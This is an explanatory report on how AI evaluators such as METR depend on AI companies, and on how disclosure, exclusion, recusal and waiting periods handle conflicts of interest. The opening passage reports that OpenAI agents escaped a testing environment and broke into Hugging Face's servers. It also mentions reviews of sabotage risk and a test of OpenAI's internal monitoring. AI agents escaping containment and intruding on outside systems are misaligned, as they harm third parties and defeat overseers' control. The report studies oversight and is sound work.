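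OpenAI had more influence on the wording of an investigation that summer. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Two METR employees and one Redwood Research employee spent six days on OpenAI's premises and wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026). Redwood Research says that OpenAI could redact non-public information, and that the investigators also edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. Some of those edits may have made the text fairer, but outsiders cannot judge this without the earlier draft.

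| METR's work | What the company provided | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude, March 2023 | Early access to models | METR had no right to disclose its findings elsewhere |
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Unredacted drafts, internal material, interviews | Some of Anthropic's answers had to stay private |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Model, reasoning traces, assurances | OpenAI had to approve the post |
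| Four-company pilot, February to March 2026 | Best internal models, raw chains of thought, internal information | No approval right, but each company could redact its own information or leave silently |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Final model, a "railfree" version, raw chains of thought | OpenAI had to approve the post and could block some conclusions |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Six days on OpenAI's premises | OpenAI could redact, but METR and Redwood could describe the scope and terms |

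AI companies have given METR much deeper access since 2023, but their control over publication has varied from one agreement to the next. METR had no legal right to the access, so each company could set different terms each time.

METR has criticised a company it works with, despite depending on such companies for access. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of automating AI research and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). It objected to the reasoning and to Anthropic's use of a small staff survey. METR's access was still incomplete. It notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and it did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

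Anthropic kept working with METR after one openly critical review. METR's *Updates* lists a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more reviews of Anthropic's risk reporting in October and November. METR also carried out an assessment at the company in October. These later projects don't show what would happen after a finding that delayed a profitable release.

METR (2026) shares information about unreleased models, including the developer's identity, only with the researchers directly involved, who use codenames. This protects the companies' secrets, but it also means fewer people at METR can notice a mistake or ask why a finding has disappeared from a draft.

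### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Access also depends on what a company's employees feel able to tell an evaluator. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. One of them says he heard that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not give details, but said its work requires a high degree of trust. A week earlier, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had mentioned reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. A company that gives evaluators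 access to confidential information does need rules on who may share what, and METR itself thinks it is valuable for developers to be able to share technical details in confidence.

The researchers dispute OpenAI's account. Korbak said it was his job to talk to METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that OpenAI gave him no more details. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the three also said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let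 outside safety monitors work inside the company.

The public evidence does not show who is right, and both accounts may be partly true. An employee whose job is to brief an evaluator could break a confidentiality rule while doing that job, especially if the rule is unclear. ABC News does not report what the three shared or which policy OpenAI thinks they broke.

OpenAI's work with METR did not visibly stop. On 22 October METR published a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses. They may have finished before the dismissals, so the publication date is only weak evidence that relations were normal.

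Whichever account is correct, employees elsewhere may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. That would matter because evaluators can rarely answer every question from written records alone, and METR's 2025 review of Anthropic drew on interviews as well as documents. A written agreement on what staff may tell an evaluator would protect both sides better than leaving each employee to guess.

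### Measurements of industry influence on AI research

Studies of industry's influence on AI research mostly count funding, authors and citations, and provide little evidence on whether company money changes findings. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, identifying funders mainly from acknowledgements. Companies funded 0.6 per cent of the papers in 1998, 11 per cent in 2020 and 9 per cent in 2022. Public and non-profit bodies funded about half between 2018 and 2022.

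From 2018 to 2022, papers with company funding had a median of 86 citations, against 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for those with none. Company-funded work therefore seems to have influenced other researchers more than its share of papers would suggest. This fits the worry that industry can steer a field's agenda, but companies also hire well-known researchers and release software that thousands of people cite, which could also explain the gap. The medians also aren't adjusted for the papers' topic or age.

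The study's most striking figures are less reliable. Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12 per cent of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of unfunded ones. These percentages match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. The h5-index is the largest number *h* for which *h* papers from a five-year period have at least *h* citations each. It was 570 for the industry-funded group and 893 for the larger group with other funding, so an industry-funded paper needed at least 570 citations to count, while a paper with other funding needed at least 893.

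Gnewuch and Ruas also describe industry-funded research as insular because it cites other industry-funded papers about 2 per cent more than average, but by the same measure both other groups favour their own papers even more. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and treat it as explaining 13.3 per cent of the variation, but the share explained is the square of the correlation, which is under 2 per cent.

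Acknowledgements omit much industry support. Authors may forget to name a funder, and they may not mention free computing or model access. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta's research blog listed more than a thousand people who had received funding or fellowships from the company, while a database search found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's money. Some of those people may have published nothing relevant, and the database may be incomplete, so the gap suggests that some funding goes undisclosed but doesn't show how much.

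Counting authors' industry ties gives much higher figures than counting industry-funded papers. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier study in which 59 per cent of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. Their own data stop in 2022 and cover none of the period in which METR negotiated its agreements.

### What a company director would add

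METR depends on AI companies because it can't get internal access to a company that doesn't want to be examined. More money would not change that, and METR was not short of it, reporting in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Keeping company employees off the boards of evaluators would not remove the dependence either, since it did not come from METR's board.

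This weakens one argument against company directors, because some of the pressure that critics describe would exist without them. It does more to weaken the argument that such directors help nonprofits get access, because METR got its deeper access with no known company director. METR's reputation and its staff's contacts more likely explain that access. For example, a separate project to test Anthropic's internal monitoring began when an Anthropic employee proposed it.

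There doesn't seem to be a documented case of a safety nonprofit getting access only because of a board seat, though directors may have made useful introductions in private. If board seats were a common route to access, company employees should sit most often on the boards of groups that test models. Among the organisations surveyed earlier, they sit mainly on the boards of a research funder, a forum for companies and charities, and an advocacy group, whose main work depends much less on unreleased models. Testing groups may avoid such seats because the conflict of interest would be so obvious, but that would still mean they manage without them.

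Giving an AI company's employee a board seat could reduce an evaluator's access to information from other companies. METR holds confidential information from several competing companies and keeps some of it from its own staff. Directors in California have a right to inspect their organization's records, so a Google employee on METR's board might be able to read what OpenAI and Anthropic had shared in confidence. Those companies would have good reason to share less unless the director gave up that right or METR found a lawful way to keep the records elsewhere.

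The seat would also bring the company's interest into decisions that are already difficult. During the pilot, METR had to decide whether to allow silent exits, how hard to contest redactions and whether to compare companies. If any of these decisions had reached the board, a member employed by one of the four companies would have had a conflict of interest. METR's managers already had reasons to compromise, and they would also have had to answer to someone whose employer benefited when they did.

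A nonprofit director who works for an AI company could not guarantee candour, because the company could fire her for breaking the same confidentiality rules that bind the colleagues METR interviews.

An evaluator could reduce its dependence on AI companies by working with several of them and by supporting laws and standards on access, such as the AEF-1 standard that METR (2025) contributed to.

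## Whether disclosing a conflict of interest reduces the harm

Disclosure means telling readers or the public about a tie without removing it. It takes little effort, and medical journals, governments and some AI nonprofits already use it. It helps outsiders find ties and may discourage people from forming some of them. There is much less evidence that it makes research or advice less biased, and in one well-known experiment it made advice more biased.

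### The medical journals' form and Open Payments

Many medical journals ask authors to fill in a standard form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). The form covers leadership roles on outside boards as well as money, so a drug company employee who sits on a patient group's board should list the seat when she publishes a paper. ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* also calls for authors to describe the sponsor's role in a study's design, analysis and writing. Reviewers must tell the editor about ties that could bias them.

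Open Payments, a US government database, instead collects reports from makers of drugs and medical devices on what they give to doctors, some other clinicians and teaching hospitals. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services publishes the data every year and says the 2025 data contain 17.07 million records worth $14.67 billion.

| | Journals' form | Open Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The author | The company |
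| What they report | All support for the paper, and other relevant ties from the past 36 months | In 2026, payments of $13.82 or more, and smaller ones if they total more than $138.13 in the year; also shares that doctors or their close relatives hold in the company |
| Who can check | The journal's editors | The doctor, who may dispute an entry, and CMS, which can audit the company |
| Penalty | The journal can treat deliberate omission as misconduct | CMS can fine the company |
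| Main gap | Ties that authors leave out | Pay that the company gives its own employees |

The journals' system depends mostly on authors' honesty and memory. Authors send the form to the journal, not to the ICMJE, according to the committee's *Disclosure Forms*. Teixeira da Silva and Daly (2023) pointed out in *Editors and Authors of Medical Journals Should Be Mindful* that some journals still used a version the committee had replaced in 2021.

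Checks on Open Payments are also light. Doctors had about six weeks to review the 2024 data before publication, but they were not required to do so. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report on the Open Payments Program* (2026) lists four completed audits in a year when about 1,800 companies reported. Three found little or nothing wrong, and CMS had not decided what to do about the fourth. CMS sent nine warning letters and imposed no fines. Reminders and similar contacts led companies to correct or update 2,170 records.

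### How complete authors' disclosures are

Payment records let researchers check doctors' disclosures. Before Open Payments existed, Okike and colleagues (2009), in *Accuracy of Conflict-of-Interest Disclosures Reported by Physicians*, used payment records that five makers of artificial hips and knees had published under a legal settlement. They compared these records with what surgeons disclosed at a large orthopaedics conference the next year. The surgeons had disclosed 245 of 344 payments, or 71 per cent.

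The presenters disclosed 79 per cent of the payments directly related to their presentations and about half of the rest. When Okike and colleagues asked some of them why they had left a payment out, the most common answer was that it had nothing to do with their topic, although the conference had asked for all payments. If a rule lets people decide which ties are relevant, they will therefore leave out some that others would want to know about. For example, an AI company employee on a nonprofit's board might sincerely think her job irrelevant to a report on a competitor's model.

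Newer studies that checked disclosures against Open Payments have found similar gaps. Wayant and colleagues (2018) looked up 344 cancer doctors who had written reports of drug trials and found that about a third had not fully disclosed their payments. Some mismatches could be mistakes by the companies reporting the payments, since doctors don't have to check their entries.

Reporters can also use the database to find large omissions in individual researchers' disclosures. In September 2018, *The New York Times* and ProPublica used it to show that José Baselga, chief medical officer of the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, had received millions of dollars from companies and left many of those ties out of his papers. He said the omissions were unintentional and resigned within days. Journals had published the papers for years without noticing the omissions, but reporters could find them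 because the companies had filed separate records.

### An experiment with jars of coins

Even a complete disclosure reduces bias only if someone behaves differently because of it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some of the students had to estimate the value of coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance, and earned more for accurate answers. Others were advisers who could examine the jar closely and write down a suggested value. There were three versions:

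1. Advisers earned more if the other student's estimate was accurate. On average they suggested about $16.50.
2. Advisers earned more if the estimate was high, and the other student did not know this. They suggested about $20.
3. Advisers earned more if the estimate was high, and the other student knew it. They suggested about $24.

Disclosure roughly doubled the bias that the payment had created. The students who received the advice trusted it less, but they didn't adjust their estimates enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. They ended up with less accurate estimates and less money than students who weren't told about the conflict, while the advisers earned more.

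The researchers suggest two reasons why advisers might exaggerate after disclosing a conflict. Advisers may expect the listener to trust their advice less, and they may feel that exaggerating is more acceptable because a listener who has been warned is responsible for what happens next. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, reports the same pattern.

The experiment is a poor model of a board in some ways, because the advisers were strangers with no reputation to protect and no professional duty to the people they advised. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, Church and Kuang (2009) let listeners pay to punish advisers, and disclosure was then associated with less biased advice. A board is probably closer to this second experiment, since directors meet the same colleagues repeatedly and those colleagues can refuse to re-elect them.

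Disclosure can also lead people to avoid conflicts in the first place. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, and those who knew they would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down. This may be the best experimental argument for disclosure, but it applies only to ties that are easy to refuse, such as a consultant's speaking fee. A researcher at Google DeepMind is unlikely to give up her job to avoid a conflict of interest at a nonprofit.

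### How doctors and journal reviewers use disclosures

Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) studied a more realistic audience in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*. They sent American internists summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs, and 269 replied. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether its summary listed a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no funder.

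The doctors' odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about three times as high when its trial was highly rigorous as when it was moderately rigorous. Their odds were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the NIH had (odds ratio 0.52, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.37 to 0.71). Company funding had a similar effect whether the trial was strong or weak.

Jeffrey Drazen, then editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the study, argued in an editorial that doctors should judge a trial by its methods. If they distrust a well-run trial because a company paid for it, patients may miss out on a good drug. However, Cochrane found a bias in company-sponsored studies that standard quality checks could not explain, so it is reasonable to trust even a rigorous trial somewhat less when a company sponsored it, though the doctors had no good way to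 work out how much less.

Readers can also fail to react to a disclosure. In *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review*, John and colleagues (2019) ran a trial of 1,480 manuscripts and 838 reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. They randomly chose which reviewers would see the full disclosure forms from the manuscripts' authors. Reviewers who saw the forms gave an average quality score of 2.74 out of 5, compared with 2.70 from those who didn't.

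Many authors had nothing to disclose, so the more useful comparison is among manuscripts with conflicts. Reviewers who knew about the conflict scored these 0.11 points higher on average than reviewers who did not, with an interval from 0.05 lower to 0.26 higher. The trial therefore rules out more than a tiny average markdown. Yet many reviewers thought conflicts mattered and believed they could correct for them.

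The two studies may have reached different results because their participants read different material. The doctors in Kesselheim's study read a short summary that gave few facts besides the funder, while the reviewers in John's study had a full manuscript and may have concentrated on its methods. John's trial also involved only one journal. Together, the studies suggest that disclosure may lead readers to apply a rough penalty or none, and neither response separates biased papers from sound ones.

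### Open Payments and prescribing

The Open Payments database could reduce harm if doctors refused more payments or if patients used the information. Healthcare Brew's *Pharma companies paid providers $14.7 billion in 2025* describes research finding that doctors who receive general payments from a company, such as meals and consulting fees, are more likely to prescribe its drugs. That association is a reason to want such a database, but it does not show whether publishing the payments changes prescriptions.

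The effect of Open Payments on prescribing is hard to measure because the programme began nationwide all at once, leaving no unaffected states for comparison. Earlier state laws provide better evidence. *"Let the Sunshine In"* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) compared doctors in Massachusetts, which introduced a disclosure law in 2009, with doctors just across its borders. Prescriptions fell in all three drug classes studied: statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics. Guo and colleagues attribute this to doctors watching their own behaviour more closely. But Massachusetts restricted gifts from companies at about the same time, so disclosure may not explain all of the decline. Pham-Kanter, Alexander and Nair (2012) found little or no effect on prescribing in an earlier study of laws in Maine and West Virginia.

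National payments have stayed roughly level after inflation despite public disclosure. General payments were $3.12 billion in 2018 and $3.92 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure also includes payments to nurse practitioners and some other clinicians whom the database did not cover in 2018, so payments to doctors alone may have fallen somewhat.

Patients rarely use data on company payments to doctors. In a national survey by Pham-Kanter and colleagues (2017), about 65 per cent of patients had recently seen a doctor who received such payments, but only 5 per cent knew whether their own doctor had. Telling patients directly may not change much either. Rose and colleagues (2021) randomly chose which of about 1,900 Cleveland Clinic patients received letters describing their doctors' industry ties. The letters increased patients' knowledge but had no clear effect on their trust or on whether they kept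 their appointments.

### Missing disclosures in AI papers

AI research often lacks even the basic conflict of interest statement that many academic journals require. Bosten and Kleinberg, who counted industry ties in papers on language processing, noted that the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the field's main conferences, did not require one in its code of ethics. They propose a statement or a checkbox at submission.

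The study identified ties from the affiliations printed under authors' names, so readers of the 16,226 papers could already see those ties. A professor who listed only her university but owned shares in an AI start-up would have counted as an academic. A disclosure checkbox would therefore add the most information in cases that the study could not detect, and the true share of papers with conflicts is probably higher than the 28 per cent it found.

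In the 2024 policy article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Bommasani and colleagues argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence about risks before adopting policies that are hard to reverse. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, found that five of the article's 17 authors had company roles that it did not disclose. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and the others had co-founded AI or data companies, including World Labs, Together.ai and Databricks. Regulation could affect all of these businesses.

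In October 2024 the authors added a note that "several authors have unlisted affiliations", but did not name the people or the companies. A legislator who read the note would know that affiliations were missing, but she would have to search for 17 names to find them.

Casper and colleagues wrote their paper partly to argue against demanding too much evidence before regulating, so they were not neutral, but anyone can check their claim about the five authors. Several of the roles were well known, which makes deliberate concealment less likely, though readers outside the field would not have known them. None of this shows that the roles influenced the article's argument, which many people without company ties also accept.

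### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

Late disclosure caused more trouble for Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models, without saying that OpenAI had paid for the work. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, compared with around 2 per cent for earlier models. Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper at about the same time.

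Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about OpenAI's role, and a LessWrong post in January 2025 drew wide attention to this. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied that Epoch AI's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for permission to tell the contributors. He also said that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions and had verbally agreed not to train models on them.

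Disclosure gave outsiders a reason to ask whether o3 had been tested fairly. Epoch AI said it would withhold the solutions to 50 problems, which would make it easier to detect a model that had seen the answers. In April 2025 it tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10 per cent. Readers could now compare OpenAI's figure with one from an outside test. The difference does not show that OpenAI cheated, because OpenAI had tested a different version of o3 with more computing power, and the set of problems had changed.

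The delay also mattered to people who had no interest in correcting for bias. A mathematician might refuse to help a company improve its models, or might ask for more money. Contributors could make that choice only if they knew about OpenAI's involvement before they wrote the problems.

Epoch AI is now much more open about its industry ties. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists OpenAI's payment for developing FrontierMath and two further FrontierMath projects with the company in 2026. It also lists work with Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and commits Epoch AI to disclosing all research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. It says that Epoch AI invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor shares, which gives the organisation a small interest in the industry's success.

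The list gives amounts for nearly all donations but none for commercial work. It shows that Coefficient Giving has given Epoch AI almost $48 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. But readers can't calculate what share of Epoch AI's income comes from OpenAI, which they would need to know to judge whether it could afford to lose OpenAI as a client.

No company director was involved in the known FrontierMath dispute. The restriction on disclosure came from a contract, so a public list of board members' ties would not have revealed it. Nonprofits that want disclosure to work also need to refuse contracts that forbid it, or at least insist on telling contributors.

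### The United Nations' AI panel

The 40 experts on the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which began work in 2026, must disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that four of the 40 have their main jobs at large US technology companies. They include Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft (AFP, *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel*, 2026).

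When the panel's first report came out in July, the public could not see what members had declared. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report named the panel's donors without giving amounts or conditions, and included no declarations from individual members. They say these omissions are not evidence of capture. The four members' employers are easy to find, so individual declarations would be most useful for the other 36, whose shares or consulting work may not appear beside their names.

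According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency publishes members' declarations of interest in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. A committee can investigate an incomplete form, but outsiders have to trust the committee. If declarations are published, anyone can investigate them, though perhaps nobody will. An organisation could publish declarations and also have a committee review them.

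Some of the disclosures in Tucker and colleagues' own article are of little use to a reader. One author served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network, whose fund also supports the panel. The article is critical of the panel, but a reader can't tell whether these ties softened the criticism or made no difference.

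### What disclosure could do for board seats

An AI safety nonprofit could publish each director's employer, advisory roles, close family links and shares in frontier AI companies, and update the list every year. This would take little work and would fill some large gaps, such as the company ties that the Future of Life Institute's board page leaves out and family links like Holden Karnofsky's.

The list would be more reliable if companies published one too. Reporters caught Baselga's omissions because they could compare his papers with the companies' records, whereas a director's own declaration is often the only record of her ties to AI companies. Each frontier AI company could publish its payments, free computing and other support for safety nonprofits, along with the names of employees who sit on their boards. A law that copied Open Payments exactly would miss those employees, because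 the database leaves out doctors who work for the reporting company.

If lawmakers react as the doctors in Kesselheim's study did, they will trust a nonprofit that discloses its industry ties less than one that has the same ties but doesn't disclose them. That gives nonprofits a reason to stay vague when disclosure is voluntary, and it is a good argument for funders to require the same disclosures from all the groups they support.

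*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after the adviser admitted a conflict of interest, but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would imply that they thought the adviser was dishonest. A director who tells her board "as you all know, I work there" before she criticises a proposal could have the same effect on her colleagues. In the study, the pressure was weaker when someone else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private, so the chair could announce the conflict and hold a secret ballot.

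Public disclosure helps least with the choice of research questions. To spot a study that a conflicted director helped block, a reader would need to know which proposals the board rejected and how each director voted, and a list of directors' employers contains neither. Disclosure would also leave the director able to vote on the next budget.

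## Rules that limit ties through exclusion, minority seats, recusal and waiting periods

Rules stronger than disclosure change who takes part in a decision. A nonprofit can keep people from industry off its board, limit them to a minority of seats, or require them to recuse themselves from particular decisions. It can also require a cooling-off period between working for a company and judging it. Medicine, accounting and air pollution research have used these rules for years, and researchers have studied some of the rules. Very little of the evidence concerns the boards of research nonprofits.

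### Exclusion at the Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute in Boston takes industry money but keeps industry out of its decisions. In 1977 the US Congress made carmakers responsible for showing that new emission controls would not create new health risks. The carmakers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distrusted each other's research, so in 1980 they set up the institute and agreed to fund it in roughly equal shares. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor.

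The sponsors have no seats on the board and do not choose the studies. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, point to the institute's two scientific committees, which work independently of the sponsors and of each other. A study goes through four stages:

1. The Research Committee chooses a topic, selects the scientists and oversees their work.
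2. The scientists submit a final report.
3. The Review Committee, which had no part in choosing or overseeing the study, assesses the report and writes a commentary on it.
4. The institute publishes the report and the commentary together, whatever the result.

The second committee is useful because people who chose a study and followed it for years have a reason to judge it favorably. The institute also makes no recommendations about regulation, so neither sponsor can hope for its support in a political dispute.

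Its best-known test began with the Harvard Six Cities study, which followed about 8,100 adults for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 the researchers reported a death rate 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, after adjusting for smoking and other factors. A larger study with American Cancer Society data found a 17 per cent difference across US cities. The EPA relied on both studies when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress disputed the findings and demanded the raw data, which Harvard would not release because it had promised participants confidentiality.

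Harvard instead gave the institute access to the data for an independent reanalysis. A team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa checked samples of the data against original records and recalculated the results, getting 28 per cent for the Six Cities study and 18 per cent for the Cancer Society study, almost the same as the original figures. The team also tried other statistical models and added factors that critics thought the researchers had missed. The link between fine particles and deaths mostly remained, but it was stronger among people with less education. In the Cancer Society data, sulphur dioxide was also associated with deaths, and allowing for it weakened the link with fine particles.

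A body that got half its money from carmakers had therefore upheld findings that much of industry wanted to discredit. This is good evidence that industry funding doesn't have to decide the result, but it is one case. Power plants and factories also produce fine particles, so carmakers weren't the only industry with something to lose. The other sponsor, the EPA, had based a major rule on the studies and had an obvious interest in seeing them confirmed.

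Opponents of the rule have used that last point against the institute. The reanalysis did not satisfy them, and in 2013 the chairman of the House science committee subpoenaed the EPA for the data. Opponents also objected that reanalyzing the same data cannot correct weaknesses in how it was collected. Joint funding gave both sides a reason to trust the institute, but also to suspect the influence of the other's funding.

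The committees can miss mistakes too. In 2002 researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that a default software setting had inflated results in a large air pollution study that the institute had funded and reviewed. Correcting the setting lowered their estimate of the rise in daily deaths for a given increase in particles from 0.41 to 0.27 per cent, and another method lowered it to 0.21 per cent. The institute organised a review of the corrected analyses and published it in 2003.

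This design would be hard to copy in AI. The reanalysis came out in 2000, three years after the EPA set its limits, and a frontier model may be obsolete in much less time than that. The design also relies on sponsors with opposed interests. If only AI companies paid into a fund, its sponsors would compete for customers but probably agree about many proposed regulations.

### Minority seats on medical panels

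Some bodies think they can't do without conflicted experts and try to limit their power instead. In *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), the US Institute of Medicine, now the National Academy of Medicine, set standards for the panels that advise doctors on treatment:

- Panel members should have no conflicts of interest whenever possible.
- If a panel needs conflicted specialists, they should be no more than a minority.
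- The chair and any co-chair should have no conflicts.
- Members should sell investments that the guideline could affect, and stop marketing or advisory work for the companies concerned.
- Funders should have no role in developing the guideline.

The rule about chairs matters because a chair influences the agenda and decides when to end discussion. The drawback is that the most prominent specialist often can't lead the panel. *Failure of Clinical Practice Guidelines to Meet Institute of Medicine Standards* (Kung, Miller and Mackowiak, 2012) examined 114 guidelines, most of them older than the standards. Among the guidelines that reported whether their chairs had conflicts, about 71 per cent of chairs had one, so the new rule would have disqualified most of those chairs.

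It is uncertain whether panels with conflicts of interest write more favourable guidelines. *Association between Conflicts of Interest and Favourable Recommendations*, a 2020 review by Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, found that favourable recommendations were somewhat more common in clinical guidelines when conflicts were present, but the data are also consistent with no difference (risk ratio 1.26, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.93 to 1.69).

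Committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on drugs provide better evidence, because their members vote in public. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined about 15 years of votes. Members with no financial ties had about a 52 per cent chance of voting for the company whose drug was under review. The chance was 63 per cent for members with ties only to that company, and 84 per cent for those who sat on an advisory board only for that company. Members with ties to several competing companies were not more likely to favour the company under review.

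As with investigators' ties in drug trials, the ties didn't necessarily cause the votes. But the pattern is relevant to AI boards because a Google DeepMind employee normally has one employer, and so is more like the members with a single tie.

Bias in individual votes doesn't always change a committee's decision. Lurie, Almeida and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns*, recalculated the results of FDA committee votes without the conflicted members. Excluding them made the margin less favourable to the drug at most meetings but never changed the majority decision. This supports limiting conflicted members to a minority, at least for yes-or-no votes on a single product. The recalculation couldn't show how much those members had persuaded their colleagues before the vote.

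Recusal can be hard to enforce. The American College of Chest Physicians let experts with conflicts discuss the evidence for its 2012 guidelines on preventing blood clots, but they were supposed to abstain from voting on the recommendations concerned. Neumann and colleagues (2013) followed up and found low compliance in anonymous votes. A secret ballot can ease the pressure that colleagues feel after a director discloses a conflict, but it also makes it harder to notice when that director votes anyway. The chair could avoid this by giving ballots only to the directors who are allowed to vote.

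### Auditors' rules and waiting periods

Company auditors have a conflict of interest because the companies they check also pay them. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from the energy company Enron for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed in 2001 after years of false accounts, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The act bars audit firms from selling many consulting services to companies they audit, requires the lead audit partner to rotate off after five years, and has independent directors choose the auditor instead of managers.

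The act also sets a waiting period. If someone who worked on a company's audit becomes its chief executive or a senior finance officer within a year, the audit firm can't audit that company. This gives the firm a reason to watch where its staff go. Before taking the job and every year afterwards, auditors must also tell the company's audit committee in writing about any relationship that might reasonably affect their independence.

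In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose similar measures for evaluators who work inside AI companies. They note that nuclear power and banking supervision also use rotation or waiting periods. Rotation reduces the chance that an evaluator grows too friendly with the staff, but each replacement has to learn the company's systems from scratch. Waiting periods reduce the temptation to soften a report in the hope of a job, but they also make evaluation a less attractive career.

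Evidence is mixed on whether the prospect of a later job makes reviewers lenient. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that, on the whole, government lawyers who later joined private practice had pursued accounting cases more aggressively, presumably because being tough demonstrated their skill. An AI evaluator could likewise impress a future employer by finding a serious flaw in its model. A waiting period seems most useful where the future employer is the company under review and would prefer a lenient result.

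The length of a director's waiting period makes a large difference in such a young field. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021, and his Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. A one-year wait would have expired by then, while a three-year wait would have kept him from overseeing the test. A waiting period also doesn't remove the financial interest of a former employee who still owns a large block of shares.

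### METR's and Apollo Research's rules

AI evaluators have written their own rules, and METR's have become stricter. In an earlier fundraising post, METR was open to gifts from individual employees of frontier AI companies if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. By late November 2026, METR could not accept any donation made "by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The phrase "at the direction of" covers gifts that an employee makes through a foundation or a fund that someone else manages.

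The old limit was loose enough that a nonprofit could get 45 per cent of its money from AI company employees. It would struggle to replace that money, although the donors might work for rival companies and disagree with one another. The new rule removes that dependence, but it also makes METR turn away donors just as Anthropic's employees are about to have a great deal to give. In the earlier post METR described fundraising as a limit on its recruiting, because it competes for staff with companies that pay far more. It can probably afford to turn down the money now, given how much it raised in 2026. A small group with two funders would find the same rule much harder to adopt.

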